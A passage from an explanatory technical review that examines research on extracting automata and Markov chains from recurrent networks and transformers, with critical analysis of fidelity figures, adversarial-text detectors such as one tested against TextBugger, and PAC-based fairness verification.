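| Borrows from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Also adds a fixed chance of staying in the same state | 82% | 92% |
| Also learns from altered copies of the training texts | 84% | 94% |

The toxic comments come from Wikipedia discussion pages and have two labels, so the 94% is the figure to compare with the 89% and 96% for film reviews. The datasets and networks differ, and Wei and colleagues cite the 2020 method but do not test it. Still, their result is harder to achieve, because the automaton has to predict the label from the words by itself. Missing transitions may also explain part of Hou and Zhou's low fidelity on film reviews, since their automata also take words as input and the Rotten Tomatoes vocabulary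 is about as large as that of the news titles.

The automaton is much harder to understand when its input symbols are words. Forty states and 20,317 words imply some 32 million transition probabilities, compared with a few in the two-cluster automaton for Rotten Tomatoes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a longer version of the work, that rules extracted for such a large vocabulary are difficult to grasp, and propose further methods for explaining them.

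The longer version also measures the distance between the automaton's label probabilities and the network's, which is 0 when they are identical. On the news titles, adding a fixed chance of staying in the same state raised fidelity from 80% to 82% but increased this distance from 0.10 to 0.13. An automaton can therefore match the network's labels more often while matching its confidence less closely, which is a reason to report both measures, particularly for a method whose main appeal is its probabilities.

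### High fidelity to a network that has learned nothing

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, apply extraction to transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer processes all the symbols of an input together and has no hidden state that it passes from one to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore train an RNN to imitate the transformer's labels and its internal summary of the input, and extract a DFA from the RNN with L\*. The DFA reads only the input. Some of their results show how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge:

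| Language | Transformer's accuracy | DFA's fidelity to the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 76.0% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 99.6% |

The test sets were roughly balanced, so the transformer's accuracy on parity was about chance, yet the DFA matched its output almost perfectly. The most likely explanation is that the transformer gave nearly every string the same label, which is easy to imitate. Its accuracy was also close to chance on Tomita 5 and 6, but its labels followed a more complicated pattern that the DFA only partly captured. Fidelity figures are hard to interpret without the network's accuracy and the score of an automaton that always gives the same answer.

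The agreement figures also depend on which inputs the researchers test. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, Da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars from a model using only its yes-or-no answers, without access to its internal vectors. They use grammars because no finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses nested to any depth. From a transformer trained on balanced parentheses, they extracted the correct two-rule grammar. But their procedure assumes that the model rejects every unbalanced string, and when they checked, the transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings they tried. The learning algorithm chose these strings, so the proportion is not an error rate for random inputs, but the errors were not apparent from the extracted grammar. The fidelity figures for film reviews have a similar limit because they come from ordinary reviews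 and do not cover texts altered to fool the network.

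## Two uses: detecting adversarial texts and checking fairness

An adversarial text is a text altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers can swap important words for synonyms, for instance, or translate a text into French and back. Dong and colleagues tested whether the automaton's probabilities could tell such texts from ordinary ones, using this score:

$$T(x)=\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x,\bar y)}$$

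Here $y$ is the label the network gives to the text $x$, $P(x,y)$ is the automaton's probability of reaching that label, and $P(x,\bar y)$ is its probability of reaching any other. For the film review, $T$ is 0.8463/0.1537, or about 5.5. The detector flags a text when $T$ is below a chosen threshold.

The idea is that attackers usually alter a text just enough to change its label, which should leave the text close to the boundary between the labels. The automaton should then give both labels similar probabilities, so $T$ should be close to 1. If $T$ is below 1, the automaton and the network disagree about the label.

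The score is very coarse with only two clusters. The automaton printed for Rotten Tomatoes has one state per cluster, so $T$ can take only four values, one for each combination of last cluster and network label. The following figures were calculated from the automaton's transition probabilities and do not appear in the paper.

| Last cluster | Network's label | $T$ | Share of training reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
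| 0 | Positive | 5.51 | 40% |
| 1 | Negative | 1.12 | 50% |
| 1 | Positive | 0.89 | 9% |
| 0 | Negative | 0.18 | 1% |

Nearly all ordinary negative reviews score 1.12, the score expected of altered texts. A threshold above 1.12 would flag 60% of ordinary reviews. A lower threshold would miss every altered text that ends in the usual cluster for its new label. If an attacker gets a negative review labelled positive and its last hidden state is in cluster 0, the review scores 5.51, the least suspicious score possible.

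### The TextBugger test

Dong and colleagues altered the test reviews with the attack described in *TextBugger* (2018). The attack finds the words that most affect a classifier's output and misspells them or replaces them with synonyms. It had already fooled commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. They then mixed 1,000 ordinary reviews with 1,000 altered ones and measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

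| Reviews and network | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=6$ | $K=8$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GRU | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, GRU | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The paper gives average AUCs of 0.85 for Rotten Tomatoes and 0.93 for IMDB. These match the averages over the two networks at the best number of clusters. Averaging across all five columns would give 0.79 and 0.87. The detector is still clearly better than chance once there are four clusters.

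The improvement seems to come more from increasing the number of clusters than from adding states to the automaton. On IMDB, the GRU's automaton has 46 states with either four or six clusters, but its AUC rises from 0.88 with four to 0.92 with six. On Rotten Tomatoes, going from 12 states to 48 raises the AUC by only 0.005. Dong and colleagues also saw no clear relation between AUC and fidelity, and left this for later work.

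One explanation is that $T$ is a rough measure of the network's own confidence. The network's probabilities depend only on its last hidden state, and using more clusters locates that state more precisely. An altered text that has barely crossed the boundary should have a probability near 50%, which the network already outputs. The natural comparison is therefore a detector that flags texts the network classifies with low confidence. Dong and colleagues don't include one, so we can't tell from their results whether the automaton adds anything.

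The reported number of IMDB reviews also doesn't match the size of the test set. Dong and colleagues say they altered the reviews in the test set and then selected 1,000 originals along with their altered versions, but they list only 933 reviews in that set. The networks classify about 84% of these correctly, which leaves fewer than 800 that an attacker could alter to cause a new mistake. Perhaps the researchers drew some reviews twice or used a larger set, which may have included reviews longer than the 50-word limit they set for the other experiments.

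A more serious gap is that the test doesn't include attacks designed to evade the detector. TextBugger stops once the label changes, but an attacker who knew about $T$ could keep replacing words until the text reached a cluster with a high score. The reasoning behind the detector gives no reason to expect it to catch such a text.

### Other ways to detect altered texts

Dong and colleagues describe their approach as, to the best of their knowledge, the first systematic one for detecting adversarial texts. This claim is hard to accept because Zhou, Jiang and colleagues had trained a model to find altered words a year before the conference paper, in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019). Their system uses BERT, a language model that considers the context on both sides of a word, to judge whether each word has been altered. A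 second model predicts the original word's meaning from its neighbours, and the system replaces the altered word with one close to that meaning.

Zhou and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered words found with the share of flagged words that were altered, and is 1 at best. Their system scored 0.80 on short film reviews and 0.51 on IMDB reviews, compared with 0.45 and 0.05 for a spell-checker. It did worst when the attacker used a word with a similar vector, scoring 0.51 and 0.20. These figures are for individual words, so they can't be compared with the AUCs. Zhou's method also learns from examples of the attacks it is meant to stop, whereas the automaton needs none. Dong and colleagues may have been the first to detect adversarial texts with an automaton, which is a narrower claim than being the first to detect them.

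Most of the same researchers later took a different approach in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They compare two different networks trained on the same task, usually an LSTM and a convolutional network. They flag a text if the networks disagree on its label or if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities, $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, is too large. Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two networks' probabilities for label $i$.

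In one example, an attack turned a positive review into "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile". Both networks labelled the new version negative, with probabilities of 97% and 68%, so checking only for disagreement would have missed it. But the divergence between their predictions was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the method caught it. Across three attacks and three datasets, the method caught about 82% of adversarial texts, compared with about 62% for checking disagreement alone.

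False alarms are a problem. The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of flagged texts that were ordinary. It averaged 26% for attacks on the convolutional network and 21% for attacks on the LSTM. Half of the test texts were adversarial, so these figures imply that the method flagged roughly 29% and 22% of the ordinary texts. If only one text in a hundred were adversarial, only about 3 or 4 of every hundred flagged texts would be adversarial. The paper does not include these calculations. The automaton's false alarm rate can't be worked out from its AUC, because Dong and colleagues chose no threshold for it.

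The 2022 method offers a way to deal with false alarms. It generates variants of a flagged text, keeps those on which the two networks roughly agree, and takes a vote on the label. With variants made by translating the text into another language and back, the method gave the correct label for 77% of adversarial texts.

This time the researchers also tested an attacker who knows the detector. They changed TextBugger to try to keep the two networks' probabilities close. Without a detector, attacks on a single network succeeded 64% to 86% of the time, depending on the dataset. With a detector made of two networks, the average success rate was 2% on news stories, 26% on Rotten Tomatoes and 20% on IMDB. The IMDB rate rose to 44% when both networks were types of LSTM, so the defence seems to depend on using networks that make different mistakes. The researchers did not compare these results with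 the automaton's score because, they say, no existing detection method was available to test.

### Checking a network for fairness

In the other application, the Markov chain summarises how a network treats groups of people. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, whose first author is Bing Sun and second author is Jun Sun, count a network as fair if, for every label $l$ and every two groups $f_i$ and $f_j$,

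$$|P(Y=l\mid F=f_i)-P(Y=l\mid F=f_j)|\le\xi$$

Here $Y$ is the network's label, $F$ is a protected feature such as gender or race, and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable gap. They set $\xi$ to 0.1, so the network may give one group a label at most 10 percentage points more often than another.

Their program runs many inputs through the network and records a short trace for each, such as start, male, "over $50,000". It estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in these traces, and model checking then gives the probability of reaching each label from each group.

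The program samples traces until it has enough for a PAC guarantee, a proof that an estimate is within a given distance of the true value with a given confidence. Sun and colleagues chose settings that should put the estimated gap within 0.01 of the true one with 90% confidence. They tested three feed-forward networks, which process a whole record at once, and an LSTM that classifies online comments as toxic or not.

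| Network's task | Protected feature | Traces | Largest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 12,500 | 0.0588 | Pass |
| Income | Age | 23,500 | 0.0498 | Pass |
| Income | Gender | 2,850 | 0.0313 | Pass |
| Credit | Age | 22,750 | 0.1683 | Fail |
| Credit | Gender | 2,850 | 0.0274 | Pass |
| Bank marketing | Age | 27,200 | 0.0156 | Pass |
| Toxic comments | Religion | 35,250 | 0.0756 | Pass |
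| Toxic comments | Race | 30,550 | 0.0007 | Pass |

The chains behind these results contain only a start state, the groups and the labels, with no clusters of hidden states. Every trace goes from the start to a group and then to a label, so the probability of moving from a group to a label is the share of that group's samples that received the label, which could be found by counting. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical test could determine whether a network is fair. They argue that a chain is more useful because it can include extra states for other features or for neurons, which may show where the unfairness comes from.

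They used such chains to choose which neurons' weights to adjust. The adjustments reduced the income network's gap by race from 0.0588 to 0.0225 and the comment network's gap by religion from 0.0756 to 0.0590, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. The credit network's gap by age fell from 0.1683 to 0.1125, which still fails the fairness check, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.5%. They don't report results from adjusting the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so it isn't clear how much the chains helped.

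The credit result also depends on how one divides people by age. The network failed with eight age groups. For a comparison with two other fairness checkers, which can handle only two groups, Sun and colleagues merged the ages into two, and the same network passed. (Neither of those tools could analyse the comment classifier, which is a point in favour of the newer method.)

Another limitation is that the program makes up the people for the first three datasets. It picks each feature's value at random and independently, so gender has no connection with occupation or working hours. If women in the real population work fewer paid hours and the network uses hours to predict income, real women would get lower predictions on average, but the random records would not show this. The program can sample from the real distribution if the user supplies it, but these experiments did not use that option.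 For the comments, the program replaced words in training examples with synonyms, which keeps them closer to real text.

### Testing the guarantee on gender

In the income network's gender test, the estimated probability of label 1 (presumably an income above $50,000) is 0.8483 for women and 0.8796 for men. The program should continue sampling until every state $p$ satisfies

$$n_p\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta'}\left[\frac14-\left(\max_q\left|\frac12-\frac{n_{pq}}{n_p}\right|-\frac23\epsilon\right)^2\right]$$

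where $n_p$ is the number of transitions out of $p$, and $n_{pq}$ is the number of those that lead to $q$. In this example $\epsilon$ is 0.005, and $\delta'$ is 0.05 divided by the five states, or 0.01. Putting in the two probabilities gives about 46,000 visits to the male state and 55,500 to the female state. The paper reports 2,850 traces in total, or roughly 1,425 for each gender.

The printed formula may explain the difference. The calculation above takes the maximum over the two labels that can follow a gender. If the program takes it over all five states, it includes transitions that never happen, such as one from male to female. For these $n_{pq}$ is 0, so the maximum is always one half, and the formula requires only about 1,410 visits to each gender. Reaching that number for both would take slightly more than 2,820 traces, because random sampling rarely splits them evenly. That total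 is very close to 2,850, but this explanation is an inference from the formula, and it fits the other rows only if some groups came up less often than others. If it is right, the program stopped when it had enough data to estimate an event that never occurs, which is far less than it would need to estimate equally well an event that occurs 85% of the time.

The network still passes the fairness check for gender. With 1,425 samples per gender, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.031 plus or minus 0.025, which is well below the limit of 0.1. But the 90% interval is plus or minus 0.021 instead of the promised 0.01. By the ordinary calculation, about 12,700 traces would be enough for that precision, so the formula gives a far larger sample than necessary under one reading and too small a sample under the other. The gap for religion is closer to the limit, at 0.0756. Whether its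 interval stays below 0.1 depends on how often the network classified each group's comments as toxic, which the paper does not report.

### When the chain contains hidden states

Sun and colleagues claim that their guarantee covers every property in CTL, a logic for describing which states a system can reach and in what order. They adapted the guarantee from an earlier theorem that Jun Sun co-wrote, in which the required number of visits also contains the factor $(1.1B)^2$. Here $B$ measures how much small errors in individual transitions can grow into large errors in the final answer. In the 2021 paper, they leave out the whole factor because, they say, it corrects for smoothing, a way of giving unseen transitions a small probability. But smoothing explains only the 1.1, and errors can grow even without smoothing.

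Suppose a state repeats 99.8% of the time and otherwise leads to "toxic" or "non-toxic", with a probability of 0.1% each. The chance of ending in "toxic" is then 50%. If the two probabilities are instead estimated as 0.15% and 0.05%, the estimated chance is 75%, although no transition probability is off by more than 0.05 percentage points. Small errors cannot grow this way in the eight tests above, because their chains have no loops, but they could in a chain built from an RNN's hidden states, which may stay in one cluster for many words.

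Sun's group has since used learned Markov chains to predict unsafe behaviour by agents that run on large language models (*PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026). Their version of the bound restores the missing factor. $B$ ranged from 1 to 481 for one set of chains and from about $10^7$ to $10^8$ for another. The full guarantee would have needed an impractical number of samples for the second set, so the group dropped smoothing there and used a guarantee that covers only the one property they needed.

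Taking more samples doesn't help if the clusters don't form a Markov chain. A cluster discards the differences between its hidden states, so the cluster a comment moves to next can depend on what came before as well as on its current cluster. The 2020 method could in principle give such a cluster several automaton states, but the 2021 method gives each cluster only one.

This can hide unfairness. Suppose a network labels every comment about one group toxic and no comment about another, and all of these comments pass through the same cluster just before being labeled. If there are equally many comments about each group, the chain gives both groups a 50% chance of being labeled toxic, so the estimated gap is 0 when the true gap is 1. Taking more samples would increase the statistical confidence in this estimate without correcting it.

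Sun and colleagues' own illustration, a chain for the comment classifier, has this structure and sorts the values of one LSTM cell into two clusters. Its probabilities of "toxic" are 0.0263 for comments about White people, 0.0362 for Black people and 0.0112 for others. The largest gap is therefore 0.025, compared with 0.0007 for race in the test without hidden states. The paper does not explain this difference, though some of it may arise because the two chains divide race into different numbers of groups. *PROBGUARD* states that the guarantees cover errors from limited sampling, but not a model whose states leave out something that matters.
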